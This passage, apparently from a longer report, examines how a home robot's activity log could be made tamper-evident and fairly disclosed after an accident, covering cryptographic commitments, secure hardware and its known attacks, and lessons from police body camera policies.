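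The order of the entries is better protected. Koisser and Sadeghi's device sends the latest value of its hash chain along with the delayed batch, and forward integrity stops someone who broke in on Wednesday from altering Tuesday's entries unnoticed. Long outages weaken the scheme, though, because it starts a new chain every hour from a random value that the device sends to the notary. A robot without a connection would have to store that value until it reconnected, and an intruder who found it could rebuild that hour's chain. Continuing a single chain until the connection returns would avoid this.

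A chain does not protect against someone who controlled the robot throughout and could write all of Tuesday's log on Wednesday night. Unplugging the router is an easy way to create that opportunity. The notary would notice that roots had stopped arriving but could not tell whether a storm or a person had cut the connection. A visitor's or resident's phone could collect roots over the home network and forward them over a mobile connection, which would shorten most gaps. If the resident is the suspect, roots forwarded by someone else's phone would be more convincing.

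### Showing one part of the record

A household can disclose one record with a single-entry proof from the Merkle tree, but if the log is encrypted, the household also has to unlock that record without unlocking the rest. *Agent Flight Recorder* computes a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. An investigator who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. This protection depends on cooperation, because if a court orders the household to hand over a batch key, every event in that batch becomes readable.

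Selective disclosure can also mislead. In the kettle case, the resident could prove that an operator connected at 3:49 and leave out his own shout of "put it down" a moment later. The proof would be valid, since it shows only that the record is in the log. An investigator should therefore ask for every entry between two times, numbered consecutively to expose omissions. With Koisser and Sadeghi's tree, a household could prove that nothing was logged at a given moment, because each moment has a fixed place in the tree and an empty place has a known hash.

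When part of a relevant record is private, one option is a redactable record, which lets the owner remove an item but keeps its hash in place. C2PA, an industry standard for signed information about the origin of images, already works this way. A reader can see that something is missing and that the rest is unchanged, but the removed item might have been the evidence.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a hidden value has a certain property without seeing the value. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) replaced a photograph's exact location with a proof that the camera was within a given distance of a public landmark. The proof was 768 bytes long and took a laptop 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check. A household could use a similar proof to show that the robot was not near the stairs when someone fell, without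 revealing which bedroom it was in.

Proofs take longer when they cover more values. When Awan and Collomosse compared lists of numbers that describe faces, a proof took about a second for 128 hidden numbers and 87 seconds for 2,048. A proof that a robot's grip stayed below a certain force for six minutes would have to cover 36,000 readings from each joint, at 100 readings a second. The robot could instead commit to the highest reading in each second as it went along. The proof would then cover 360 readings from each joint and, at a similar time per number, take a few seconds.

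The household might want to blur a child in the background and prove that the clip is otherwise the one the robot recorded. Mikołajczyk, Hassanizadeh and Ebrahimi (2025) extended zero-knowledge proofs to blacking out and blurring chosen areas of still images. Video takes much more computation. A system presented in 2025 needed about 2.4 hours on consumer hardware to make a proof for a two-minute clip at 720p. At that rate, a 90-second clip from each of four cameras would take just over seven hours. *Two-Level IVC* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same system can need 60 GB of memory, far more than most home computers have. The method it introduces needs no graphics processor and lets the user speed up the proof by allotting more memory. In a test that converted 720p video to greyscale, raising the memory from 0.22 GB to 1.1 GB made the proof 32 times faster. *zk-Cinema* (Frolov,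 Guo and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the work by expressing common edits as matrix multiplications, and describes its system's performance as competitive with earlier ones.

Seven hours is tolerable after a serious injury, when the investigation will take weeks and a laboratory can lend a computer, but it is far too long for routine use on the robot.

Another method takes less computation and needs only hashes. The robot could divide each frame into tiles and commit to each tile separately. The household would then hand over the tiles showing the robot's hand and the table, but only the commitments for the others, so the child would appear as black squares. With 144 tiles per frame and 30 frames a second, the hashes would take up about 83 MB per camera for ten minutes of video. The robot would have to compress each tile separately, which makes the files larger, and the black squares would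 still show that the household had hidden something and where.

### A commitment is not a copy

A notary can't restore a destroyed recording. The robot's video buffer overwrites itself after ten minutes of activity, so if nobody saves the clip of the kettle, the notary will hold valid roots for video that no longer exists. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges this limit and says the commitment still proves that a log existed.

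Koisser and Sadeghi's scheme cannot stop someone from deleting every entry either, but it makes the deletion conspicuous. Constant-rate sending weakens that evidence, because a robot sends the same stream of roots while charging as it does while pouring tea. A resident who has wiped the log could therefore claim it was empty. A receipt on a phone or an operator's computer could disprove that claim for the entries stored there, but no second party keeps the motor readings or the video.

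The resident who gave a careless command may well prefer a suspicious gap in the log to a clear record. The visitor with the scalded arm might use the gap to support a complaint about missing evidence, but she could not learn from it who or what opened the robot's hand. She could learn that only from a second copy that neither the resident nor the maker can reach.

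## Can secure hardware protect the log from the people who hold the robot?

A designer could try to put that second copy inside the robot, in hardware that prevents anyone from changing or erasing it. Banks do something similar when they put a secret key in a payment card's chip and give the card to a customer they have no particular reason to trust. But a bank can block a card within minutes, whereas a robot may spend ten years in the home of the person its log incriminates. That person can open the casing at any time and buy a second robot of the same model to practise on.

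The maker may never touch the robot again after the sale, but it signs the software that the hardware accepts as genuine, including the software that writes the log. Secure hardware that only the maker can unlock would therefore stop the resident from changing the log but still let the maker change it.

### What each kind of hardware protects

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a separate security chip found in most recent laptops. It generates keys, keeps them inside the chip and signs data on request. It also records the order in which the computer started its software, as *AI Identity* (2026) describes. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), each robot carries a TPM. The control system checks hashes of a robot's software and a key unique to its chip before admitting it to the fleet, which keeps out clones. But a TPM relies on the data the main computer gives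 it, so it will sign a false log entry if an intruder who controls that computer requests it.

TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors, gives the processor a normal mode and a secure mode. Ordinary software runs in the normal mode and cannot read the secure mode's memory. A logger in the secure mode could keep working after an intruder had taken over the robot's operating system. But the device's maker usually decides what runs in the secure mode, so TrustZone does little to protect the log from the maker.

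Apple's Secure Enclave is a small second processor on the same chip as the main one. It starts from its own fixed code and has a key, set during manufacture, that software can use but not read. It is more isolated than TrustZone's secure mode, which shares a processor with the rest of the software, and unlike a separate TPM, it has no exposed wiring to the main processor. Apple doesn't sell it to robot makers, but they can buy other chips with a similar layout.

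Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV encrypt the memory of a program or a whole virtual machine on a server, so that the server's operating system cannot read it. The processor also hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer vouches for, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. A home robot would not normally contain a server processor, but a maker or notary might store logs on such servers, and much of the recent research on physical attacks concerns them.

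All these designs require trusting somebody. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the current version of SEV, names AMD and whoever physically hosts the machine, who must not attack the chip. The host is a cloud company in a data centre, but in the kettle case it is the resident.

### One log entry, from key to attestation

Suppose the robot with the kettle has a security chip of the TPM kind. The entry "open hand", from 3:50:12, would pass through these steps:

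1. In the factory, long before the accident, the chip generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the chip, and the chip's manufacturer signs the public key to confirm that it belongs to a genuine chip.
2. Each time the robot starts, every program hashes the next one before running it. The chip combines that hash with the value already in a register: R_new = H(R_old, hash of the next program). The last item in the sequence is the file that contains the model. Short of a restart, nothing can return the register to an earlier value, so a program that starts late cannot hide what started before it.
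3. At 3:50:12 the logger writes the entry, with the source of the command and the sensor readings, and adds it to a Merkle tree.
4. At the end of the minute, the chip raises a counter by one. It then signs the tree's root, the counter and the register together.
5. The robot encrypts the entry and stores it on an ordinary memory card. The chip releases the decryption key only while the register holds the expected value, so nobody can read the card by starting the robot with different software.
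6. An investigator later sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it along with the register, and the investigator compares the register with the values for the maker's released versions. This is remote attestation, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

The chip signs once a minute because small security chips are slow and the memory behind their counters wears out. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of signatures by hashing every entry inside a secure enclave and signing the hashes only when an auditor asks. Hashing the model takes little time. If a robot hashes 1 GB a second, a 10 GB model file adds ten seconds to its start-up.

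The counter reveals when the resident has replaced the whole log with an older copy, which evolving keys alone cannot do. If he made the copy when the counter read 41,200 and the robot was then active for four more hours, the restored log ends at 41,200 but the chip's counter reads 41,440. The log is therefore missing 240 minutes. This check works even if the robot was offline all afternoon and the notary received nothing.

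Attestation also helps investigate one of the suspected causes. If the maker says the robot had not yet installed the update that weakened its grip, the signed register can show that it had. But the register records the software as it was at startup, so it may not change if an intruder exploits a flaw in a running program.

The encryption can also make the log inaccessible. If the spilled water destroys the chip, the log on an intact memory card is unreadable unless somebody else holds a copy of the key. A software update also changes the register, so the robot has to lock the key to the new value before the update or lose access to the log.

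### Storage that can only grow

The security chip reveals deletions but doesn't prevent them. Write-once hardware adds protection by putting the log behind a device that accepts new entries and ignores requests to change old ones.

For *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) built such a device from a small ready-made computer board connected to the monitored machine by USB. The board tracks where the next entry goes with an index that only rises. Before the machine does anything that often precedes an attack, such as starting a new program, it waits until the board has confirmed receipt of every earlier entry. Other entries reach the board within 15 milliseconds. The design includes about a second of backup power, so that an attacker can't destroy the latest entries by cutting the supply. The machine ran ordinary programs 6.3% slower on average.

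Even a 15-millisecond delay in protecting log data can be too long. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that a simple attack needed only about 5 milliseconds to overwrite log data in memory. Their system, OmniLog, moves each entry into protected memory before the event it describes can happen, then writes it to protected storage afterwards. It uses TrustZone on Arm processors and a comparable feature on Intel-type processors, with average slowdowns of 3.2% and 3.6%.

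They also found that, across 164 known attacks on the Linux kernel, the best of seven common sets of logging rules captured an average of 15.4% of the relevant events. Write-once storage could not have preserved the other events, because they were never logged.

Zhao and colleagues, whose Nitro logger needs no special hardware, object that hardware-based logging is slow under heavy load and impractical to install on general-purpose computers. The objection is weaker for a robot because its maker chooses every part. The robot imagined earlier produces 480 bytes of motor data 100 times a second. Ahmad and colleagues found that sending a 512-byte block over USB took about 90 microseconds, so sending each set of readings separately would occupy the connection for about 9 milliseconds per second.

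*The Reverse File System* (Guardiola Múzquiz, González-Gómez and Soriano-Salvador, 2026) describes a cheaper version, a write-once "black box" called Socarrat, built from a Raspberry Pi and a 1 TB disk for about €100. It works offline, and a robot is one of the possible hosts given in its design. It appears to the host as an ordinary USB disk, but it keeps only additions to the log and discards attempted edits. When it detects an attempted edit, it can also seal the real log and let the intruder go on changing a decoy. An investigator can later compare the two to learn what the intruder wanted to hide.

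Storage that never deletes anything eventually fills up. With 64 GB, a recorder could hold about three months of the robot's motor history but less than two days of its video. When HardLog's board is nearly full, it stops accepting new entries and signals the machine to halt any activity that would need one. Halting this way could endanger a person the robot is lifting.

The larger difficulty is the kind of attacker these systems assume. Ahmad and colleagues exclude physical attacks. Gandhi and colleagues assume a company computer with sound hardware, trustworthy administrators and an employee who may not change its security settings. In a home, the person who might tamper with the log is also the administrator, and he can open the robot. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues do consider someone who opens their black box, but concede that he can alter the contents. Against him, the hardware provides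 only tamper evidence, which software already provided.

### What physical attacks have broken

Research from 2025 and 2026 lowered the estimated cost of breaking even expensive protected hardware. In 2025, KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with a module costing less than €50. Someone with limited access to a server's motherboard could carry out the attack, which they called Battering RAM, without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek reported that an earlier attack on AMD's protection needed only $10 of equipment.

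The TEE.fail attack followed a month later and works on newer machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel, as *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes. A resident who owns the machine may find that easier than an outsider.

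| Attack | Protection broken | Access needed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the older DDR4 memory | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) | AMD's protection on EPYC Milan processors | Software only | None |

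The most serious result for a log is that Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated, trusted Intel machine. The key let them sign statements that a program was running under protection when it was not. A resident who extracted a robot's key could similarly sign a statement naming any software version.

The chipmakers do not dispute the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announce no plans for a fix, because neither company ever claimed to protect against physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that software changes could reduce the risk but would probably be expensive, and that nobody had found evidence of criminals using the attack. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

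The companies' position is reasonable, since they designed these products for guarded buildings. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that machines in data centres resist such attacks better because few people can get near them, and some services now accept only processors in known secure locations. That remedy doesn't work for a robot kept in someone's home.

An attacker does not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the third attack in the table, which used only software to extract the secret from which the processor derives its attestation key.

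### A robot that stays in a suspect's home

None of these attacks involved a robot, and a robot's chips differ from a server's. Cars are a closer comparison, because their owners also keep them for years and sometimes want to falsify what they record, such as the mileage. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the owner as a distinct type of attacker, with unlimited time and the option to buy spare parts to experiment on. Basic equipment costs tens of dollars. Seven of the ten published attacks the paper examines used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four included an attack on the cryptography.

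Breier and Hou also found that common methods of assessing risk underrate this attacker. The international standard for car security gives three example methods for rating an attack's feasibility. Two of them rate every attack that needs physical access as "very low", whether the key sits behind an open service port or in a hardened chip. A robot maker that used either of those two would conclude that the resident posed almost no threat.

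The first person to break a component may need weeks or months, but once the method is published, others need only the instructions and the same equipment. A repair shop could then offer to alter robot logs, much as some dealers have wound back odometers. Each robot should therefore have its own key, so that someone who extracts the key from one robot can't forge the logs of others.

How useful a stolen key is depends on when the thief gets it. If the resident extracts the robot's signing key three weeks after the kettle accident, he can sign a new version of that afternoon's log, but it won't match the roots the notary received that afternoon. He would have needed the key before the accident, which is unlikely because few people prepare for one. Hardware that resists attack for a few months is therefore useful if the robot reports to a notary every minute, and much less useful on its own.

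Someone who plans to do harm has time to prepare. A carer who intended to use the robot to confine an elderly man to his room could extract the key beforehand and send the notary false roots from the start. Inspecting the chip afterwards might reveal the intrusion, but investigators probably can't rely on this, because KU Leuven has warned about attacks that leave no trace.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a protected recorder with an aircraft's flight recorder. One party seals the flight recorder, another controls who opens it, and the crew do neither. A robot whose maker designs, seals and reads the recorder would lack that separation. Buying the security chip from another company restores some of the separation, because the maker then can't create attestation keys that a court would accept as genuine.

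### Publishing the software that writes the log

A separate chip does not stop the maker from writing a logger that keeps false or incomplete records. If version 7.3 of the software omits every command from remote operators, attestation will still correctly show that the robot was running version 7.3. Someone independent of the maker has to inspect that version to find the omission.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 to process AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, offers a model. Apple wanted to persuade customers that its servers would not keep their data. It publishes the software image of every production release and enters the image's hash in a public log that can only grow. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it. Outside researchers can run the released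 software on a Mac, and Apple pays for the flaws they report. Apple could still write software that keeps customers' data, but it would have to publish that software before phones would send it requests.

A robot maker could do the same with the logger, which is a small program compared with the rest of the robot's software. For the model, it could publish only a hash, which would identify the exact version without giving the model to competitors. A special update that the maker sent to one household after an accident would then have a hash that is not on the list. Investigators need the current list, because a legitimate update could look suspicious to someone using last month's copy.

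The comparison with Apple is weaker for hardware. Apple keeps its servers in its own data centres and photographs their components before sealing each case with a tamper switch. The robot sits in a living room, where the people who hold it have physical access to the logger. Researchers also have an obvious reason to examine software that handles millions of people's requests, but they may not bother with the logger in a robot that sold 3,000 units. A regulator or an insurer might have to pay for that inspection.

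### Valid signatures on false data

Attestation can establish that an approved logger and an approved model were running at 3:50, but not whether the robot's hand was closed then. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed on a robot arm that authenticated data could differ from what the arm had physically done, and that statistical checks on the data mostly failed to detect the difference.

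The demonstration succeeded every time, whether the arm's standard security features were switched on or off. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) describes those features, which belong to a widely used set of robot software. The robot's components prove their identity to each other, send only the messages they have permission to send, and encrypt them. This protects messages in transit but doesn't check them against the physical world. The same tools use the word "enclave" for a group of components that share a security policy, with no protected hardware involved, so a buyer who sees the word on a specification sheet can't assume the robot has a secure chip.

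Shen and colleagues propose that a small protected chip beside the sensor sign each reading, with a counter, as it is taken. Software elsewhere in the robot could not then invent readings or replay old ones. For 40 joints, each read 100 times a second, 64-byte signatures would add 256 kB a second, more than five times the motor data. Signing one batch per joint per second would reduce this to under 3 kB a second.

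Signed sensors are worth having where a false reading could shift the blame, which in the kettle case means the touch sensor, the motor's position sensor and the cameras. They protect against software that falsifies readings, but against little else. If somebody tapes over a camera's lens, the camera will still sign the image. Signing at the touch sensor also puts the key in a fingertip, which a resident can reach more easily than a chip deep in the robot's body.

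Cross-checks between sensors, such as touch against motor current, can expose an accidental fault. They are much less effective against forgery, because someone who controls the computer that collects both readings can make them agree. They become effective again when the readings travel by separate routes. For example, the battery could keep its own signed record of the power it supplied, which would show a slight drop when the arm lost the weight of the kettle. Evidence from outside the robot is better still. If the log shows the hand closed until 3:50:20 but a visitor's phone recorded the crash at 3:50:12, the log is wrong even if its signatures are valid.

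### Owners and repairers

Much of this hardware makes a robot harder to repair. If every fingertip signs its readings with a key that the recorder has to recognise, the robot may reject a working replacement fitted by an independent repairer. iPhones have displayed warnings when fitted with a screen or battery that Apple had not matched to the phone. A robot maker could use accountability as a reason to do the same and charge more for repairs. It could also refuse its online services to any robot whose attestation shows modified software, even if the owner had only removed a feature that sent data to the maker.

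Much of the conflict comes from failing to separate blocking software from recording it. Some devices check software at start-up and refuse to run anything the maker has not signed. The register in a TPM only records what started, and others decide what to do about it. A robot's recorder could work like the TPM register. The owner could install other software or replace a finger, and the log would show that on 4 March the robot began running a program the maker had never released, or that a new touch sensor with its own key had replaced the old one. If the kettle then fell, the owner would have to explain the change, but he could still repair his robot.

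This freedom should not extend to the recorder. Repairers need service ports, but attackers often get in through them, as Breier and Hou's seven cases show. A port that connects to the motors and sensors but not to the recorder would be enough for most repairs, with each use entered in the log. Safety may justify stricter limits on a few other parts, such as the controller that caps grip force.

Residents also need to read their own log, at least to know what it contains about them. Socarrat allows this, since the host can read the log like any other file. In HardLog, only a designated administrator can retrieve entries from the board, and that person can also delete them to make room. Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog as a research prototype for companies, where an IT department can be the administrator, and Microsoft archived the code in August 2025.

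A household has no obvious candidate for administrator. A resident who held the administrator's key could erase the evidence against himself, and the maker could do the same. The recorder could instead have no administrator and delete old entries by a fixed rule. If the rule were thirty days by the clock, anyone who could set the clock forward could trigger the deletion. Thirty days of normal use, counted by the security chip at 240 minutes a day, would be harder to fake, although someone could still use them up in five days by leaving the robot active around the clock. Somebody must also be able to suspend the deletion after an injury, and the visitor with the scalded arm could not do this without an account on the robot.

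## What do police body cameras teach about who controls a recording?

A visitor scalded by a robot may have no way to stop it from deleting its log. Someone hurt by a police officer in New Jersey has more power over the record. If she appears in the officer's body camera footage, she can have it kept for at least three years, and she can watch it before deciding whether to request that.

Police body cameras are the best-studied case of a record that the person under scrutiny can influence. The officer usually turns the camera on and off, and the officer's employer usually stores the footage. Police forces have tried several ways to limit that influence, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

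### Who starts the recording

Police officers often start their body cameras by hand, which gives them a choice about when to record. Recording the whole shift would remove that choice, but many cameras lack the battery life for ten hours of recording, as AM 920 The Answer's *Why ICE's body camera policies make the videos unlikely to improve accountability* explains. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Body Worn Camera Policy* (2022) requires officers to record whenever they respond to a call or begin another enforcement encounter with the public, and to keep recording until it ends. They may start late only if an immediate threat to their safety prevents them from turning the camera on.

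Rules like these do not guarantee a recording. Peterson and Lawrence (2024) examined about 1.07 million instances in which a Milwaukee officer attended an event. Officers activated their cameras in 41.5% of calls from the public and 44.1% of activities they had started themselves. Some of those events may not have needed a recording. A Los Angeles review is stronger evidence because it covered 53 serious uses of force, including 33 police shootings. The Los Angeles Times article *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021) reports that, of the 218 officers who had cameras and were required to use them, seven never switched them on and 41 did so late without justification.

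Katz and Huff (2022), in *The Achilles Heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, studied 146,601 incidents in Phoenix and found that camera activation varied with the officer, the situation, the organisation and the neighbourhood. An investigator therefore can't assume that unrecorded incidents resemble recorded ones.

Missing recordings can also go unnoticed. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *Failure to activate* reports that one Utah officer failed to turn on his camera 103 times in three months. A lieutenant discovered this only when he looked for footage of a suspect who had confessed to arson and attempted homicide.

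Some police forces now start cameras automatically. When an officer in Portland, Oregon, switches on the emergency lights or draws a gun or stun weapon, a Bluetooth signal goes out for 30 seconds and activates every compatible camera within range, so a colleague's camera may record even if the officer's own fails. The Portland Police Bureau describes this system in *0620.00 Body-Worn Camera Use and Management*, a directive it is reviewing.

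Atlanta's cameras also start automatically when triggered by firearms or emergency equipment. Its officers recorded 88% of encounters in 2024, up from 33% in a review covering 2016 to 2018, according to Officer.com's *Audit* (2025). The figures do not measure how much of the improvement came from automation. About 20% of the recordings still started late or ended early.

A robot can avoid much of this problem because a logger needs far less power than the robot's motors. The event log and motor history should start whenever the motors have power, and neither the owner nor the operator should have a setting to stop them while the robot can move. Starting an operator session could also trigger a saved video clip, as drawing a gun does in Portland.

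### What the buffer misses

Body cameras use ring buffers to recover some of what happened before the officer pressed the button. The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE (2025), requires at least 30 seconds. Portland also saves 30 seconds, and Baltimore's policy, *Body-Worn Camera (BWC)*, requires at least 60. In both cities the buffer holds video without sound. An officer who activates the camera just after firing would have video of the preceding moments but no audio to show whether anyone shouted a warning.

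Recording without sound protects officers' private conversations between calls, and a household would have even more reason to want that protection. But it could also leave out evidence. If the resident shouted "put it down" just before the kettle fell, silent video would show the robot's hand opening but not the shout that may have caused it. The robot could keep the text of commands addressed to it and discard other speech, although it would lose any shout that its software failed to recognise as a command.

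### Filming inside a private home

For home robots, the most useful difference between police policies is whether an officer in someone's home must stop recording when the occupant asks. New Jersey officers must tell the occupant about the recording before entering. If the occupant asks them to stop recording, officers must do so immediately unless they are investigating a crime, responding to an emergency or expecting to use force. The camera records the request and the reply before the officer turns it off. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning law enforcement mobile video recording systems* made this a legal duty. In Portland, an officer does not have to stop recording just because an occupant asks.

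| | New Jersey | Portland | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of recording | By hand, at a call or encounter | By hand, plus automatic activation | By hand, at the start of enforcement activity |
| Request to stop filming at home | Officer must agree, with exceptions for crime, emergencies and force | Officer keeps recording unless another rule requires or permits a stop | Homes are not on the list of places where filming is banned |
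| Explanation for a gap | Officer usually states the reason aloud before switching off | Officer states it aloud and writes it down | Officer gives a statement |
| Viewing footage before a statement about serious force | Banned | Banned for the officer involved in deadly force | Allowed |

New Jersey's rule lets a family that called the police about a stolen bicycle keep its living room from being recorded. But an encounter can turn violent after the officer turns off the camera, and the officer may not have time to restart it. Portland's rule produces a more complete record but gives the family less privacy.

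Unlike a body camera, a home robot can separate the choice to stop filming from the choice to stop other records. Any resident could stop the video in a room while the robot continued to log its motors, its commands and their sources. The robot would also log the change, with an entry such as "video off in the bedroom, 15:42, request from resident's phone", and add another when filming resumed. A carer who meant to hurt someone could still stop the video first, but investigators would have the motor history, the time of the request and the account that sent it.

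Someone should also check logs for gaps before an accident happens. District of Columbia Code's *Body-Worn Camera Program; reporting requirements* (2022) requires the mayor of Washington, DC, to publish figures on the camera programme every six months, including how often cameras failed and why, and how many investigations the police opened into failures to switch them on. Robots could report a monthly count of unexplained gaps to the maker or a regulator without sending any recordings, which would show which models often lose their logs.

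### Should a witness see the recording first?

Police chiefs and civil liberties groups disagree about whether officers should watch their footage before they give a statement. The Major Cities Chiefs Association (MCCA, 2024) argues that memory is unreliable under stress, and that lawyers will use innocent mismatches with the video to attack an officer's credibility. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that viewing can create false memories or help an officer lie. Both could be right, since viewing might correct honest mistakes and also help some officers invent a story.

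New Jersey usually lets officers view footage before they write a report, if they disclose that they did. It forbids this after a shooting, a death or force that causes significant injury, and when the officer knows of a complaint about force, bias or dishonesty. In Portland, an officer involved in a deadly force incident must tell investigators within 48 hours what he perceived, before he or they watch his footage. After less serious force, officers first give a supervisor their account and can then watch the video before they write the report. This order preserves the officer's memory and still allows corrections. ICE officers may watch first even when they must make a formal statement about force, but their reports must say that they did.

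The same order would suit a robot accident. The resident, the visitor and the operator would each describe what happened before seeing the log. If the resident learned first that the microphones had missed his shout, he could leave it out of his account. The operator's employer is harder to hold to this order because its engineers may have examined the session data within hours. At a minimum, the investigator needs to know who had read which records before each statement.

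### Who can obtain the footage

Police departments differ widely in how much footage they release. Chicago's police watchdog routinely publishes footage of shootings and other serious force within 60 days, while Philadelphia's police very rarely release any, according to *ICE will release body camera video only when seen in the agency's "best interests"* (Foley, 2026). Madison, Wisconsin, is considering a 15-day deadline for releasing footage of police shootings, according to Police1's *Wis. city officials iron out bodycam implementation after fatal OIS* (2026). R Street's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025) recommends statewide rules to reduce these differences.

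ICE aims to release footage of a death or serious injury within about 72 hours, but only if it decides that release is in its own "best interests". Its director can also withhold footage indefinitely. The agency's acting director objected to the reporting on this policy, according to the Associated Press's *ICE takes issue with AP reporting on policy to release body-worn camera footage* (2026), but ICE's directive does use the phrase "best interests". A robot maker with sole control of the recordings could apply the same test and publish the clips that showed a careless customer.

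People in the footage may have their own right to see it. According to the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, D.C., they can watch it at a police station only if nobody else in it is identifiable, and they can't get a copy. If someone else is identifiable, they can request a redacted version, in which the police hide the other people. Most clips from a shared home would show someone else who is identifiable, so a robot's log needs a practical way to redact.

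Redaction also gives power to whoever does it. ICE hides its officers' faces, names and badge numbers in anything it publishes. That protects them from harassment but makes it harder for the public to connect an officer with earlier incidents. ICE requires its staff to preserve the original and log who made the changes. The equivalent for a robot would be to give the investigator the original clip and everyone else the redacted one.

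### A record of every viewing

New Jersey police departments must log each time someone opens a recording. Each entry lists the date and time, the recording, the viewer, the person who approved the viewing where approval was needed, and the reason, with a case number where relevant. ICE also records who watched and why. These logs cannot stop a curious officer from watching footage of a neighbour's bedroom, but a supervisor can use them to question him about it.

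In a home, the audit trail matters most between people who live together. If a husband reads the log of his wife's day, the robot should record that he did so and show her the entry. If he owned the robot and only the owner could read the trail, it would be of little use to her. The trail also has to cover the maker's support staff, since images from Roomba test homes leaked through people whose work gave them access.

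Some police forces also allow live viewing. In Baltimore, authorised users can watch the feed from an officer's camera while it records. Portland forbids its officers to use live view or to activate a colleague's camera remotely. Portland's rule is the better model for a household, because a maker that could start a robot's camera remotely could create a central feed whenever it chose.

### When footage must be deleted

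New Jersey requires police to keep recordings for at least 180 days and then delete them permanently. The minimum rises to three years if a person in the recording complains or asks for it to be kept. Recordings of an officer using force are kept until the deadline for suing the officer has passed, and evidence in a prosecution is kept as long as the case requires. ICE keeps all recordings until the National Archives approves a retention schedule.

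A fixed deletion schedule protects both the police and the people they record. If a department deletes unremarkable recordings after 180 days, nobody has reason to suspect a deletion on day 181, but a deletion on day 20 needs explaining. Storing recordings indefinitely avoids losing evidence, but the department keeps accumulating footage from inside people's homes.

Even 180 days is far too long to keep continuous indoor video, but New Jersey's provision for letting an injured person extend the period is useful. A button on the robot's body that saved the latest video and suspended its deletion would let a visitor do this without an account. The hold could expire after 180 days unless somebody had made a claim, so that video of a family's home wouldn't be kept forever because of a forgotten button press.

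In New Jersey, if an officer breaks the recording or retention rules, a person suing the police for misconduct can also reasonably assert that the missing footage would have supported the claim. The court then presumes that it would have, unless the police prove otherwise. This is fair because the police control both the camera and the archive. In the kettle case, the resident might have deleted the log or the maker's software might have failed to write it, so a court would have to establish who caused the gap before holding it against anyone.

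### Does recording change behaviour?

Supporters of body cameras often claim both that people behave better when a camera is running and that footage helps establish what happened. When Washington's police began issuing cameras in June 2015, the Metropolitan Police Department's *Body-Worn Camera Program* (2015) stated that the cameras had "proven effective" in reducing violent confrontations, use of force and complaints. The department was then starting the largest randomised test of that claim to date.

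Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. They compared the groups for about seven months after cameras reached each district. Officers with cameras uploaded an average of 665 videos a year, against 14 for the others, so most followed their assignment. The main analysis covered 1,922 officers in the seven police districts, and the yearly differences per 1,000 officers were:

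| Outcome | Difference with cameras | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | +74 | 87 |
| Complaints from the public | +57 | 41 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | 277 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For use of force, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more, so the trial does not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

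Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* describes the best-known earlier experiment, held in Rialto, California, in 2012, which suggested that cameras calmed encounters. Officers there used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. But Yokum and his co-authors point out that earlier trials typically had small samples or assigned cameras by shift. When cameras are assigned by shift, the same officer works with a camera on some days and without one on others, and habits from one kind of shift may carry over to the next. In trials at several British and American sites, use of force rose at some sites and fell at others.

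Yokum and colleagues checked whether something had hidden an effect of the cameras in Washington. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras might have influenced both groups, but use of force and complaints did not change in either group after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have been deterring misconduct, but the cameras had no effect at night either, when fewer people film. Officers also seemed to comply with the rules, and the researchers put compliance at 96% even on the few days with fewer videos than expected.

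Reviews have reached similar conclusions. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a review of 30 studies found that cameras may not substantially affect most behaviour, but that restricting officers' freedom to switch them on and off may reduce the use of force. A later analysis put the average reduction in force at 9.6%. The Council on Criminal Justice cautions that this figure depends mainly on one study that found a large effect and whose methods are disputed.

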